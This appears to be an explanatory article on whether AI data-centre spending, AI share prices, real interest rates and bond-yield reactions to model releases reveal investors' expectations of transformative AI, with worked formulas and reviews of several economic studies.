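Executives have said they would rather build too much than too little. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts in July 2024 that the risk of underinvesting was dramatically greater than that of overinvesting. Zuckerberg said in September 2025 that misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars would be very unfortunate, but that investing too little was the greater risk. In October 2026 Jassy called AI a once-in-a-lifetime opportunity.

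A company with this attitude will build more than it expects to need. Suppose it thinks demand is equally likely to fall anywhere between 50 and 150 units of computing, so its middle forecast is 100. If each missing unit costs it as much as each idle one, it should build 100. If a missing unit costs three times as much, it should build enough to meet demand in three cases out of four, which is 125 units. If a missing unit costs ten times as much, it should build about 141.

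Anyone who took the 125 units as the company's forecast would overestimate that forecast by a quarter. If all five companies had overbuilt by a quarter for this reason, spending of about $1,960 billion would match their middle forecasts, and M would be 2.2 instead of 2.7, which is still a large expected jump. Unequal losses could explain a good part of the spending, but probably not a sevenfold increase since 2022 unless the companies also thought very high demand had become much more likely.

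### Why spending may understate expectations

Wachter and Wachter point out that managers can also invest too little, because they dislike risk, stick to old plans or prefer a quiet life. The formula also assumes that the last dollar invested earns only its required return. If companies expect it to earn more, they must believe in a larger jump than the formula implies. A monopolist would limit capacity to keep prices high, so its spending would understate its expectations for AI. Jessica Wachter doubts that this is happening now, because the companies are competing fiercely.

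Shortages probably matter more. Hood's remark suggests Microsoft would have spent more if more capacity had been available. Nvidia also can't make as many chips as its customers say they want.

Some AI executives predict far more than the spending implies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said a data centre could hold the equivalent of a country of geniuses by around 2028. Wachter and Wachter interpret this as 300 million extra workers, each producing $175,000 a year, for a total of $52 trillion. They estimate the AI sector's output after 2027 at $2.3 trillion, so it would have to grow 22-fold, which would take about three more 2.7-fold increases. If the five companies were confident of this, they would presumably want to build much faster than they are now, though shortages make it hard to say how much faster.

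### How spending overshoots and then falls

Spending on equipment swings much more than its use. Suppose a cloud company's customers need 200 units of computing this year, 400 next year and 500 the year after, and a quarter of its machines wear out each year. Next year it must buy 200 units for growth and 50 as replacements, or 250 in total. The year after, it needs only 100 for growth and 100 as replacements, or 200 in total. Its purchases fall by 20% that year, while use of its computing grows by 25%.

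AI investment falls much further in Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario. Managers are right about the 2.7-fold jump, but no further jump follows, and investment settles at $441 billion a year, 60% below the study's estimate for 2027. That would hurt Nvidia badly, but it would not mean that the companies had been wrong about AI. The risk of such a fall is one reason chipmakers can have low multiples when their earnings are near a peak.

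Long building times make the swings worse. Robin Greenwood and Samuel Hanson studied this in *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* (2015), using data from 1976 to 2011 on dry bulk ships, which carry cargoes such as coal and grain. When demand for shipping rises, freight rates rise at once, but new ships take a year or more to arrive. Owners earn a lot in the meantime, so they pay high prices for used ships and order many new ones. Greenwood and Hanson found that high earnings and heavy ordering predicted low returns for investors.

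Their explanation is that shipowners slightly overestimate how long high demand will last and pay slightly too little attention to the ships their competitors are ordering. The Baltic Dry Index, which tracks the cost of hiring such ships, fell by 94% between May and December 2008. The financial crisis caused much of that fall, and the ships ordered during the boom kept arriving for years.

AI companies could easily make the first error. The second seems less likely among the hyperscalers, because they are few and announce their spending plans every quarter. It may be more common among the smaller companies that rent out AI computing. Elon Musk estimates that more than 200 of these could run into financial trouble (Financial Express, *Meta's $95 billion AI bet*).

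Duplicate orders can make demand look larger than it is. If a customer needs 100 chips but expects suppliers to deliver only half of what it orders, it may order 200. Suppliers then see twice the true demand and expand to meet it. Once the shortage eases, the customer cancels the extra orders. Companies planning data centres can do the same with power by applying for a connection in several places and building in only one.

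The same expectation can also appear in several companies' accounts. When an AI developer agrees to rent computing power for several years, the cloud company signs contracts for chips, and the chipmaker signs contracts for memory. An analyst who adds up these commitments counts the same expected customers three times. Alphabet's purchase commitments rose from $332 billion at the end of March to $924 billion at the end of September, and Meta has committed about $825 billion, according to The Straits Times' *Meta eyes record US$95 billion equity raise to fund AI expansion* (2026).

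### Suppliers and lenders

Chipmakers increasingly help to pay for their own sales. Nvidia has taken part in 121 investment rounds this year, compared with 13 in 2022, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia, AMD To Invest $4 Billion In Meta* (2026). It is investing $3 billion in Meta, which agreed in February to buy about $50 billion of Nvidia's products. AMD is investing $1 billion and has given Meta rights to about 10% of AMD's shares as part of a sale worth about $60 billion. Nvidia's $3 billion is about 6% of Meta's order, so it can't explain much of Meta's spending.

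In a larger arrangement, Blackstone and three banks are financing a $63 billion purchase of Broadcom's chips for lease to Anthropic, and Broadcom has guaranteed the chips' value up to the amount the banks are lending. At the cloud company CoreWeave, equipment financed by its suppliers, mainly Nvidia, grew more than twelvefold in 2025. Cloud companies also support other businesses, and by the end of March Alphabet had provided or offered over $70 billion of backing for other companies' data centres and energy supply.

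A sale that the supplier finances is weaker evidence of demand than a cash sale. At a gross margin of 75%, chips that sell for $10 billion cost about $2.5 billion to make. A chipmaker that lends the customer the whole price recovers its costs once the customer repays a quarter of the loan, so it can afford to lend to customers who will probably fail. It can afford such loans only if the chips would otherwise go unsold, because during a shortage it would be giving up $10 billion in cash from another buyer.

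Until recently, the largest companies could pay for their data centres from their profits. But over the year to September, the free cash flow of the four largest spenders fell by 70%, from $209 billion to $62 billion. In the third quarter it was negative at Amazon, Alphabet and Meta. The five companies in the Wachter study sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, LaC News24 reports. Alphabet has increased its share offerings to $84.75 billion, and Meta plans to raise up to $97.5 billion, according to *Meta eyes record $97.5B equity raise for AI*.

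Some companies need outside money to keep building data centres. Musk said in October that debt markets had become difficult for companies with little revenue outside AI data centres. If lenders stop funding these companies, their spending will fall, whatever their managers believe about AI progress.

### The telecoms boom

In the late 1990s, American telecoms companies spent enormous sums on fibre-optic networks to carry internet traffic. The technology succeeded, and most of the investors lost money. Telecoms investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP, according to Wachter and Wachter. The five companies' capital spending was 1.2% in 2025 and will be about 2.5% in 2026. (This somewhat overstates the comparison, because it divides the companies' worldwide spending by the American economy.)

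Telecoms companies were right that internet traffic would grow rapidly, but the mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that it was doubling about once a year, not every 100 days as many of them believed. Doubling every 100 days would have meant nearly 160-fold growth over two years, instead of fourfold. Engineers also learned to send far more data through each fibre, so the same traffic needed fewer fibres. The research firm TeleGeography estimated that companies were using less than 3% of the installed fibre in 2002.

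The boom also had the other features of an investment cycle. Lucent, which made telecoms equipment, agreed in 1998 to lend the start-up Winstar up to $2 billion, largely to buy Lucent's products. Winstar went bankrupt in 2001, and Lucent's shares fell from over $80 in 1999 to less than $1 in 2002. Cisco, which sold the equipment that directs internet traffic, had received duplicate orders during a shortage of parts, and in 2001 it wrote off over $2 billion of unsold inventory. Together, telecoms companies lost about $2 trillion of market value.

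Cisco's revenue tripled between 2000 and 2025, yet its share price did not pass its March 2000 peak until December 2025. The spending in 1999 was a correct sign that the internet would change the world, but a very poor guide to how much fibre the world would need by 2002.

Jessica Wachter told The Capitol Forum that AI spending resembles the fibre boom more than the dot-com share bubble, because companies are building real things. She added that the cables eventually proved useful, and that people can overreact to the fibre glut by investing too little. The study instead compares AI spending with the building of American railways. Their track grew from 9,000 miles in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916. The country later abandoned 63% of it, but income per person had nearly tripled in the meantime.

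AI chips lose more of their value than fibre or railway track when demand arrives late. A cable that lay unused in 2002 could still carry traffic in 2012, but a chip left idle for four years would be close to worthless if chips last only four years, as Wachter and Wachter assume. Buildings and power connections would keep much of their value, but they make up only about a third of the cost.

### High share prices as a cause of spending

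Data-centre spending may reflect what investors believe rather than what managers believe. In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026), high share prices cause companies to invest, and the investment can later justify part of the prices.

The economist Ricardo Caballero's model starts with the ratio q, the market value of installed capital divided by the cost of replacing it. When q is high, a company can spend a dollar on a data centre and investors will value it at more than a dollar, so it builds:

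Growth rate of capital = ψ × log(q) − δ

Here δ is the rate at which capital wears out and ψ measures how strongly companies respond to prices. If ψ were 0.5, say, a 20% rise in q would raise the capital stock's annual growth rate by about 9 percentage points.

The model's economy can settle at a low or a high level of capital. AI does work that people used to do, so more income goes to the owners of capital, who save a large part of it. Their saving lowers interest rates, which makes a larger capital stock worth maintaining, so the high level can sustain itself. But an economy that starts at the low level stays there if investors price everything correctly, because the first data centres don't earn enough to start this process.

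A period of excessive optimism can move the economy from one to the other. Suppose investors believe that AI capital will earn an extra return of x₀ a year, and they are wrong. They learn slowly from disappointing results, so after t years they still believe in an extra return of

x = x₀ / (1 + h × t)

where h is the initial speed of learning. If x₀ is 6% and h is 0.5, the belief falls to 3% after two years and 1.5% after six. All this time, it keeps share prices and investment high.

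The outcome depends on whether capital passes a threshold before the belief becomes too weak. If it does, share prices still fall, but the data centres remain in use and the economy moves on to the high level. If investors learn too quickly, prices crash and the capital stock shrinks back to where it began. In both cases, wages stay at or above their starting level, and the owners of capital bear the cost because they overpaid.

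Caballero doesn't estimate which path the economy is on, and the paper's numerical examples are only illustrations. The threshold also depends on how much the owners of capital save, and nobody can measure that well enough to say how close the economy is to the threshold. But the model separates three questions that people tend to confuse when they argue about an AI bubble: whether the technology is productive, whether share prices will last, and whether the data centres will stay in use.

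High share prices and heavy spending shouldn't count as two independent pieces of evidence. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will be extremely profitable, and that high prices and high spending are each twice as likely if it will be as if it won't. Treating them as independent raises the probability to 80%. If companies are spending only because prices are high, the spending adds no further evidence and the probability should be 67%.

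Share prices and data-centre spending are most clearly linked at companies that sell shares to pay for data centres. Meta offered 40 million common shares at $625 each to raise $25 billion. At half the price it would have had to issue 80 million, and its shareholders might have objected. The link is weaker in the short run because companies have already signed contracts. Alphabet, for example, kept its 2026 guidance unchanged in the week its shares had their worst day ever. Microsoft was the only one of the four largest spenders that still generated cash after its capital spending in the third quarter. It therefore depends least on investors' mood, and its plans are probably the most independent evidence of what managers expect.

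## What economic theory says share prices and interest rates can reveal

Some economists think government bond interest rates are a better guide to how fast investors expect AI to change the world than Nvidia's share price or its customers' spending. Bond rates, unlike the other two, don't depend on which companies will profit from AI. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish made this case in January 2023 on the Effective Altruism Forum. They were writing about transformative AI, which they defined as AI that either raises economic growth to 30% a year or more, or causes human extinction.

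People would save less if they expected AI to make them far richer within ten years, or to kill them, because they would have little or no use for the savings. With less money available to borrow, borrowers would have to offer higher interest rates. If investors thought transformative AI was close, long-term real interest rates should therefore be very high.

### The rate equation

The argument uses a standard formula, known as the Ramsey rule, with extinction added:

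Real interest rate = ρ + γ × g + p

Here ρ is impatience (how much people prefer spending now to spending a year later), g is the expected yearly growth of consumption, and p is the yearly risk of extinction. The number γ measures how fast the value of an extra dollar falls as consumption rises. If γ is 2, a person whose consumption rises by 1% values an extra dollar about 2% less.

A lender gives up a dollar of spending today and gets it back next year with interest. The interest has to make up for next year's dollar being worth less to the lender, because the lender is impatient, will be richer by then, and may not be alive.

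With impatience of 1% and γ equal to 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real interest rate of 3%, and growth of 30% gives 31%. If growth stays at 2% but humanity faces a 10% risk of extinction each year, the real rate is 13%. The real rate is appealing as a signal largely because both faster growth and a higher risk of extinction raise it.

Actual rates were far below these levels. Chow and colleagues measured them with inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, and found no real rate above 5% in their data. American ten-year and thirty-year real rates were both 1.6% at the end of 2022, and the British government sold a fifty-year bond at a real rate of −2.4% in autumn 2021. Chow and colleagues concluded that either investors did not expect transformative AI within 30 to 50 years, or the bond market was badly wrong.

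Real rates have risen since then. In early December 2026 the ten-year real rate was about 2.5%, assuming expected inflation of 2.5%. That is 0.9 percentage points higher than at the end of 2022, but still ordinary by historical standards.

### How much a chance of fast growth moves the rate

The jump from 3% to 31% assumes that everyone is certain of fast growth. If investors think it is merely possible, the jump is much smaller, because a bond's price is an average over the futures they consider possible.

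An inflation-linked bond that makes a single payment of $100 in thirty years is worth $41.20 today if the future is ordinary and the real interest rate stays at 3%. If AI makes growth jump from 2% to 30% after ten years, the bond is worth 34 cents today. Investors who are unsure which future to expect will pay an average of the two values, weighted by how likely they think each future is, and that price determines the bond's yield.

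| Chance of the AI future | Thirty-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
| 25% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 5.4% |
| 90% | 11.0% |
| 100% | 20.9% |

The average depends mostly on the ordinary future because the bond is worth so little in the one with explosive growth. A 10% chance of extinction within thirty years has the same effect, also adding about 0.4 percentage points to interest rates. So today's rates are strong evidence that investors aren't close to certain of explosive growth, but weak evidence against a 10% or even a 25% chance of it.

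An observer would need to know what the rate would be without AI to detect a chance that small, and economists don't know this to within a percentage point. Rachel (2025) puts the neutral real rate, the one that neither speeds up nor slows down the economy, between 0% and 1.2%. Raising the chance of the AI future from zero to 25% would move the rate by less than the width of this range. Rachel lists AI among the forces that could raise the rate, along with deglobalisation and a fall in what investors will pay for safety.

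AI can also raise interest rates without anyone expecting it to transform the economy. Companies that borrow to build data centres compete with other borrowers for the same savings, even if they only expect to sell a lot of software. In May 2026 a Reuters columnist linked rising borrowing costs to the AI boom, citing a Goldman Sachs estimate of $7.6 trillion of AI capital spending over five years. Wachter and Wachter include very fast growth in their scenarios but estimate that the safe rate rises by only about half a percentage point.

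Uncertainty has a second effect, which lowers the rate. People who can't tell whether AI will make them rich or poor may save more as a precaution. In the simplest version of the theory, this saving lowers the rate by half of γ² times the variance of growth. If γ is 2, an extra percentage point of expected growth raises the rate by 2 points. But if AI also raises the standard deviation of growth from zero to 10 percentage points, the extra saving lowers the rate by 2 points, leaving it unchanged.

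### Evidence from many countries

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) tested whether real rates follow expected growth in practice. They used inflation-linked bonds from 14 countries and professional forecasts of growth and inflation from 89. Earlier researchers had mostly estimated expected inflation from past inflation, which can be badly out of date. According to *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026), these researchers had found a weak or even negative link between growth and real rates.

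The new data showed a positive relationship between expected growth and real interest rates. Where forecasters expected GDP to grow one percentage point faster over ten years, the real rate on inflation-linked bonds was 0.6 percentage points higher. When forecasters revised their growth forecasts, rates moved in the same direction, by about half a point on average for each point of revision. According to Andrews and Farboodi, a June 2026 version of the paper again reports that real rates rise with both expected and actual growth.

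Expected growth and interest rates are linked, but changes in expected growth explained only 1% to 10% of the changes in rates. The 2023 version also had no finished evidence on causes, because a planned test using patent announcements was still in progress.

A bigger difficulty is that nobody has seen growth expectations change as much as they would with transformative AI. Chow and colleagues removed cases where forecasts of GDP growth moved by more than half a percentage point between surveys, because the data around them were noisy. A jump from 2% to 30% is 56 times that limit. If the average estimate of about 0.5 still held, 30% growth would mean a real rate of about 16% or 17% instead of 31%, still far above anything in the data.

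There is even less evidence on extinction, so Chow and colleagues looked at how individuals respond to the risk of their own death. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment lengthened their lives. Americans who learned early that they carried the gene for Huntington's disease, which usually shortens life to about 60 years, were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. Both results fit the theory, although neither involves a risk that everyone shares.

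The theory also assumes that growth makes people value an extra dollar less. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth can take different forms. The economist Philip Trammell has shown that new products can keep the value of an extra dollar high however rich people become. Someone who already has every comfort may still be eager to save for a treatment they expect AI to invent in 2040. Such saving would hold interest rates down, though extinction risk would still raise them.

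### Extinction, seizure and private companies

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish think share prices are a much worse signal than interest rates. They give four reasons in *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*, an appendix to their forum post, and repeat them in their paper.

The most important reason share prices can hide expectations about AI is that shares are worthless if AI kills everyone. Suppose a share is worth $100 in an ordinary future and $200 if AI goes well. Investors who expect an ordinary future pay $100. If they come to believe there is a 50% chance of an ordinary future, a 25% chance that AI goes well and a 25% chance that it causes extinction, the share is still worth $100, because 50% of $100 plus 25% of $200 is $100. The share price would not reflect the change in their expectations, but real interest rates would have risen.

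Even if AI goes well, the owners of AI companies may not keep the profits. In 2023 OpenAI capped its investors' returns, though it has since dropped the cap, and some people wanted AI companies to promise to give away any windfall above a certain size. A government could still nationalise a company that built transformative AI, or tax away most of its profit. If investors see an even chance of this, they will pay only about half as much for the possibility of success, and the share price will understate what they expect the technology to do.

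The companies that build the technology may also be private. Chow and colleagues pointed out that if investors had expected OpenAI to build transformative AI within a year, no share index would have shown it directly.

This objection is weaker now that Anthropic has sold shares to the public. It listed on 19 November 2026 and ended its first day worth about $1.75 trillion, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). That was roughly 26 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. Nvidia's market value on 4 December was about 7 times its revenue on the same basis. Ordinary investors could already invest in Google DeepMind through its owner, Alphabet, and in the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax, which listed in Hong Kong in January 2026.

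To justify its price, Anthropic needs about $1.05 trillion of yearly revenue within ten years, or growth of 31% a year, if we scale Damodaran's August estimate for a $2 trillion valuation. That revenue would equal about 1% of today's world economy. This would be extraordinary for one company, but investors could expect it without believing that the whole economy will grow by 30% a year.

Anthropic's shares are a more direct measure of hopes for AI developers than Nvidia's, and the two can move in opposite directions, as they did on 4 December. But Anthropic's share price has been very noisy so far. Fortune reported that it dropped below the $83 offer price within a week of the listing and stood about 45% above it by 4 December. Expectations about the next thirty years are unlikely to have changed that much in a fortnight. The company sold only about 5% of its shares in the offering, so a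 fairly small group of buyers and sellers sets the price. OpenAI remains private, and the company that eventually profits most from AI may not exist yet.

### Why faster growth can lower share prices

Chow and colleagues' last objection is that faster growth raises future profits but, by the rate equation, also raises the rate at which investors discount them. The effect of the higher discount rate can be larger.

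To see when this happens, suppose companies pay dividends that grow at the same rate g as the whole economy, and ignore risk. The steady-growth formula then gives

Price ÷ dividend = 1 / (r − g)

Substituting ρ + γ × g for the discount rate r gives

Price ÷ dividend = 1 / (ρ + (γ − 1) × g)

With impatience of 1% and γ equal to 2, expected growth of 2% gives a price-dividend ratio of 1 / 0.03, or 33. If expected growth rises to 10%, the ratio falls to 1 / 0.11, or 9. Today's dividend is the same in both cases, so share prices fall by almost three quarters. They fall because the discount rate rises by 16 percentage points, from 5% to 21%, while dividend growth rises by only 8 points.

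If γ is 1, the two effects cancel and faster growth does not change the ratio. If γ is below 1, faster growth raises the ratio. For example, with γ at 0.5 and impatience of 3%, raising growth from 2% to 4% doubles the ratio from 50 to 100.

Economists often state this condition in terms of the *intertemporal elasticity of substitution*, which measures how readily people move spending from one year to another when interest rates change. In this model it equals 1 / γ, so growth lowers share prices when the elasticity is less than one. The forum appendix reverses this, stating that prices fall when the elasticity is greater than one. The paper repeats the mistake, then contradicts it in the same paragraph with a correct example, in which an estimated elasticity of 0.1 would make share prices fall strongly.

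Nobody knows whether the elasticity is above or below one. Chow and colleagues note that macroeconomists usually assume it is below one, while economists who study asset prices usually assume it is above. Their interest-rate evidence favours the second assumption. Under the standard theory, the half-point rise in rates for each extra point of expected growth is an estimate of γ, and a γ of about 0.5 means that faster growth raises share prices. They don't put much weight on the exact figure, and errors in measuring expected growth would make it too low. Even so, their evidence for using interest rates also weakens one of their arguments against using share prices.

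### Comparing AI shares with other shares

A reader of the appendix suggested comparing AI companies' shares with other companies' shares. Suppose an AI company's share will make a single payment of $200 in ten years, and another company's share a single payment of $100. At a discount rate of 5%, the shares are worth $122.78 and $61.39. If faster expected growth raises the discount rate to 21%, they fall to $29.73 and $14.86. Both lose 76%, so the AI share is still worth twice as much.

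Suppose investors also come to expect three times as much from the AI company, or $600. At 21% its share is worth about $89, which is 27% less than at the start. Someone who watched only this share would conclude that investors expected less from AI. The ratio of its price to that of the other share has risen from 2 to 6, which correctly shows that they expect three times as much.

The comparison also removes the effect of extinction risk, because extinction would make both shares worthless. Andrews and Farboodi show that the relative price of two assets that pay at the same time depends only on futures in which money still has value. The comparison is therefore a cleaner measure of expected AI profits, but it doesn't show how likely investors think extinction is.

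In practice the discount rate doesn't cancel exactly. AI companies' profits tend to lie further in the future than a supermarket's, so a higher rate lowers their share prices more, and their shares are riskier. The ratio also shows only how much of the economy's profit investors expect AI companies to win. If AI doubled every company's profit, the ratio wouldn't change. Finally, nobody can observe Nvidia's price in a world without advanced AI, so nobody can tell directly how much of its value comes from hopes of an AI boom.

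### When fast growth lowers interest rates

The rate equation represents everyone as one person whose consumption grows with the economy. If AI makes some people richer and takes away other people's wages, the safe interest rate depends on how the buyers of safe bonds expect to fare, and they may be the ones who lose out.

Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) describes a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University in which AI automates most human work and economic growth rises from 2% to 11% a year. In the model, the safe interest rate falls to near zero, and the equity premium, which is the extra return investors expect from shares over safe bonds, rises from 6% to over 20%.

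The rate falls because people who live on their wages and can't invest in risky assets save as much as they can before AI takes their jobs, according to the passage of the paper quoted in Blockworks' *AI could send interest rates higher*. They put the money into safe assets, which drives down the return. The rate equation also gives a lower rate if g is the growth these workers expect in their own consumption. With impatience of 1% and γ equal to 2, workers who expect their consumption to shrink by half a percent a year will accept a real rate of zero, however fast the rest of the economy is growing.

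In 2023, Chow and colleagues anticipated the point about inequality. They replied that rich people's preferences affect asset prices more because they own more of the assets, and that an economy can't grow by 30% a year without benefiting nearly everyone. The first reply works well for the Treasury market. Many of its largest investors can also buy shares, so workers who are shut out of the stock market seem unlikely to set the price. But rich investors may also want safe bonds if they find AI shares very risky. The second reply is a guess about conditions nobody has observed.

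*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) had earlier reached the opposite result. In its model, AI also replaces human workers, but a household with 10% more capital when AI arrives gets control of 10% more AI labour. Households therefore compete to own capital beforehand. Lending money means giving up capital, and with it a claim on future AI labour, so lenders demand a very high rate. One-year interest rates rise to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without the competition.

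So the same expectation, that AI will soon do most human work, can produce an interest rate of nearly zero or 16%, depending on who can buy what. Maresca describes the two papers as bracketing the range of theoretical possibilities. This is a serious problem for anyone inferring AI timelines from bonds, because they may not know whether expecting AI soon should raise or lower rates.

Good news about AI can lower interest rates in other theories too. In Caballero's model, the owners of capital grow richer and save much of the gain. Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron argue that faster growth would improve the American government's finances and make its bonds safer. Economists have sought such explanations partly because Andrews and Farboodi found that bond yields fell around the releases of major AI models.

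In Maresca's low-rate model, AI expectations still show up in the equity premium, which is above 20%. Investors expect to earn more than 20% a year on shares while bonds earn almost nothing. The premium would be a better signal than the bond rate if economists could measure it reliably. But they can only estimate expected returns on shares by making assumptions about future profits, which brings back the problems of working backwards from a share price.

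### AI shares as insurance

People may buy AI shares as partial insurance against losing their income to AI. In *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), Andrew Chen of the Federal Reserve Board considers a household that does this and works out the consequences for prices.

In Chen's model, there is a small chance each year of a *singularity*, meaning a sudden leap in what AI can produce. When one happens, total consumption rises by 50%, but the typical household's share of it halves, so the household consumes 25% less than before. Dividends from AI companies grow 3.2-fold, while dividends from other companies grow only 1.2-fold. Because the household is poorer, it values an extra dollar about three times as much as before (Chen sets risk aversion, γ, at 4). AI shares therefore pay best when the household most needs the money, so it will pay extra for them.

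| Yearly chance of a singularity | Chance that it causes extinction | Price ÷ dividend, AI shares | Price ÷ dividend, other shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 0% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 0% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1% | 20% | 20.5 | 12.0 |

A 1% yearly chance is enough to make AI shares twice as expensive as others relative to their dividends. Extinction risk narrows the gap, because AI shares have no value as insurance if they pay out after everyone is dead.

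If part of what investors pay for Anthropic shares is for insurance, they expect less revenue than a breakeven calculation implies. Similarly, a homeowner may pay $1,200 a year for a policy that pays out $1,000 a year on average, and anyone who took the premium as a forecast of the damage would overestimate it by a fifth.

Chen's result depends on households being unable to buy shares in most of the companies that would benefit, because founders and early investors hold them or because the companies don't exist yet. If households could invest in all of these companies, they could insure themselves fully and most of the premium would disappear. Anthropic's listing lets households invest in one more of them, so in this model it should slightly reduce what investors will pay for other AI shares.

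The evidence for the insurance effect is thin. The paper points out that the Nasdaq index, which contains many technology companies, has risen about 50% more than the S&P 500 since 2015, but faster profit growth could explain that just as well. Nvidia's shares, at about 9 times expected earnings, also show no obvious insurance premium. AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper from Chen's outline, and Chen warns that one of its propositions, on whether households would want to block AI, is incorrect as written, though the warning doesn't concern the share-price results.

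### Who would correct a thirty-year mistake?

Using these prices as a forecast assumes that investors with better information trade on it until prices are right. Chow and colleagues consider this a sensible starting point. They estimated that if the bond market was wrong about AI, there was easily $1 trillion to be made in US Treasury bonds alone. An investor who was sure the market was wrong could bet on rising rates, or borrow cheaply and spend the money while it was still useful.

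A commenter on the appendix replied that nobody has much reason to look for this mistake. Most of the money in markets belongs to pension funds and wealthy people, who pay managers to find investments that will go up. Managers aren't paid to work out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10% and advise clients to spend their savings.

This argument is convincing for extinction, where the bet never pays out in any useful way, but less convincing for growth. A trader who expects an AI boom in 2040 can profit before then, as soon as other investors come to expect it too.

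Other investors may take years to agree with a trader who expects interest rates to rise. Suppose the thirty-year real rate is 2.5% and the trader thinks it should be 4%. The trader borrows a thirty-year inflation-linked bond that makes a single payment at the end, sells it, and plans to buy it back for less. If other investors agree within a few weeks, the bond's price falls by 35% and the trader makes a large profit. If they take ten years, the bond has only twenty years left to run and the gain is about 25%, or less than 3% a year, before the costs of borrowing the bond. If the rate first falls to 1.5%, the trader is down 34%, and clients will probably leave before the bet becomes profitable.

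Swings of that size are common. The US ten-year real rate rose from below −1% in March 2022 to 1.6% at the end of the year, mostly because the Federal Reserve was fighting inflation. That rise was slightly larger than the one produced by a 50% chance of explosive growth in the thirty-year example. A trader who is right about AI could therefore still lose money when an inflation report moves rates.

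*Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (Mercatus Center, 2026), recorded in March, discusses why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were still not showing up in interest rates. Investors may disagree with Silicon Valley, but markets can also be slow to correct much simpler mistakes about AI. Before Nvidia's November results, for example, investors expected revenue barely above the company's guidance, although Nvidia had beaten its guidance comfortably for a year.

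## How markets react when new AI models are released

A share price or bond yield reflects everything investors expect, so it is hard to tell how much of it is due to AI. The change in a price on the day a new model is released is more informative, because investors learn something about what AI can do while taxes, competition and central-bank policy stay mostly the same. An *event study* compares price changes around chosen dates with price changes at other times.

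The market's reaction to a single release is weak evidence, because other news moves prices in the same weeks. If a bond yield typically moves by 0.06 percentage points a day for unrelated reasons, those moves add up to about 0.33 points over 30 trading days, enough to hide a reaction of 0.1 points. Averaging over 30 separate releases reduces this noise to about 0.06 points. With a window of 60 trading days, the averaged noise would be about 0.085 points, so the same reaction would be harder to detect. Averaging reduces the noise this much only if other news doesn't tend to arrive at the same time as the releases.

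An event study also measures only surprises. If investors expected an excellent model and got one, prices shouldn't move, however much progress the model represents.

### Bond yields around thirty releases

The economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi have done the most thorough study of this kind. The July 2026 version covers 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025. Andrews and Farboodi chose these companies because their models most consistently ranked near the top of Arena, a website where people compare AI systems' answers.

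They measured US government bond yields from 15 trading days before each release to 15 days after, and again with 30 days on either side. The days before a release matter because some outsiders see models early. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, had access to GPT-4.5 a week before its public release.

Sixteen of the 30 dates fall in 2025, so many of the windows overlap. Andrews and Farboodi handle this with a regression:

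Change in yield on a given day = sum of α_j over all releases + everything else

Here j is the number of trading days since a release (negative before the release), and α_j is the average effect at that distance. For a day that falls 3 trading days after one release and 10 before another, the effects add up to α₃ + α₋₁₀. The sum of the α's across the window is the total change around a typical release.

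Long-term yields fell around releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and were still lower six weeks later. Yields on inflation-linked bonds fell too. The decline usually began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, too early for METR's week of access to explain.

To test whether this could be luck, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random placebo dates, each matching the number of real releases in each year. The p-value is, roughly, the chance of a result at least as extreme if releases had no effect. In a second test, they kept the real dates but shifted the yield data by up to 199 trading days. This accounts for companies timing their releases in response to each other, but it can only use releases up to early July 2025.

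They also sorted the releases using forecasts on Metaculus. The median forecast date for the arrival of general AI moved earlier around 17 releases, which they call "faster", and later around the other 13, which they call "slower". The table gives their p-values, corrected for the number of bond maturities they tested.

| Releases | Comparison | 15 days either side | 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
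| All | Placebo dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All | Shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| Faster | Placebo dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| Faster | Shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| Slower | Placebo dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |
| Slower | Shifted yields | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Economists usually look for a p-value below 0.05. The 30-day results meet that standard only for faster releases (those that made forecasters expect AI sooner), and only against placebo dates. Doubling the smaller p-value in each row allows for the fact that two windows were tested. With placebo dates, this gives 0.078 for all releases and 0.014 for the faster ones. There is therefore fairly good evidence that yields fell around faster releases, and weaker evidence that they fell around releases in general.

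Over the shorter window, twenty-year yields also tended to fall more when Metaculus forecasters moved their dates earlier by a larger amount. The rank correlation between the two changes was 0.59, with a p-value of 0.003 after correction across maturities. Over 30 days, the correlation for the same bond was only 0.17, with a corrected p-value of 0.441.

Dropping any one release date makes little difference to the results. Dropping two or three can remove the statistical significance, but yields still fall around the faster releases. These checks matter because a few dramatic weeks could explain the results. For example, Silicon Valley Bank collapsed on 10 March 2023, four days before OpenAI released GPT-4 and Anthropic released the first Claude. The result for long maturities also holds after controlling for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news, and in comparisons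 with the dates of central-bank meetings, inflation reports and bond auctions.

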